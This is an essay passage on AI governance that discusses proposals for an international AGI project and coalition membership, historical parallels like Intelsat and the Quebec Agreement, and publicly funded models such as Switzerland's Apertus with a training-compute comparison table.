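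Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty that is still a work in progress. The paper argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. In related work, Forethought suggests that such projects should limit only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research by AI, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. It also proposes an international convention that would take effect once AI passed agreed thresholds. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month while countries drafted treaties. A month is very little time to write a treaty, so most of the drafting would have to happen beforehand.

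The hardest choice for a multinational project is which countries to admit. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what countries should want if the first AGI project might end up governing the world. It favours a temporary coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares, which would promise outsiders large benefits and respect for their sovereignty. Intelsat, a satellite organisation founded in 1964, similarly began under interim rules, with members voting in proportion to their investment. This gave the United States more than half the votes. A permanent agreement in 1973 reduced American control.

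A coalition could end the race if it included China, but the other members would have to trust China with technology that might decide a war. If they left China out, it would still be a rival, with more countries against it.

Even allies may not keep their promises. Aschenbrenner's model for an alliance is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and Britain built its own bomb. The smaller members of an AGI coalition would therefore have reason to insist on hosting some of the chips, so that the largest member couldn't shut them out once the project succeeded.

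### Public models beside private ones

A government can also build its own AI without taking over anyone else's. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) uses "public AI" to mean models that public bodies fund, provide and govern, and that anyone can use. Public AI could be a government service alongside commercial ones, a national agency, or something like a library that offers access to several models.

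One of the most ambitious examples is Switzerland's Apertus, which two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They published the model's training data and methods as well as its weights. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A standard estimate of the computing operations used in training is six times the product of these two figures, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴.

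The table compares Apertus with other models. An international group of researchers built BLOOM using a French public supercomputer. The figures for GPT-4, Grok 3 and the national project are from Berg and Ho.

| Model | Training operations, in units of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| BLOOM (public computer, 2022) | 0.4 |
| Apertus (public, 2025) | 6 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 21 |
| Grok 3 (xAI, 2025) | 400 |
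| Possible American national project (2027) | 200,000 |

Apertus used less than a third as much computing as GPT-4, which came out two and a half years earlier, and about one-sixtieth as much as Grok 3. It would also fall below the 10²⁵ threshold in the House bill to pause advanced AI.

Europe could train a much larger public model. The EU expects each gigafactory to have about 100,000 advanced chips. Even if these were only as fast as Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, and ran at 40% of their top speed, in about four months one gigafactory could match the amount of computation used to train Grok 3. However, the gigafactories' customers will also want to use the chips.

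Apertus is currently too small to show whether a state could reach AGI safely, or to calm the race the way some economists hope a cautious public competitor would. Private labs have no reason to slow down for a rival that can't win. Vincent and colleagues warn that public AI could become irrelevant if it can't compete with private products.

They also describe benefits that don't depend on being at the frontier. Officials who build a model learn things about AI that they couldn't learn by regulating it. Researchers can examine how a public model works, whereas companies often keep those details secret. A public model could also guarantee everyone a basic service, though a weaker one than the frontier labs sell.
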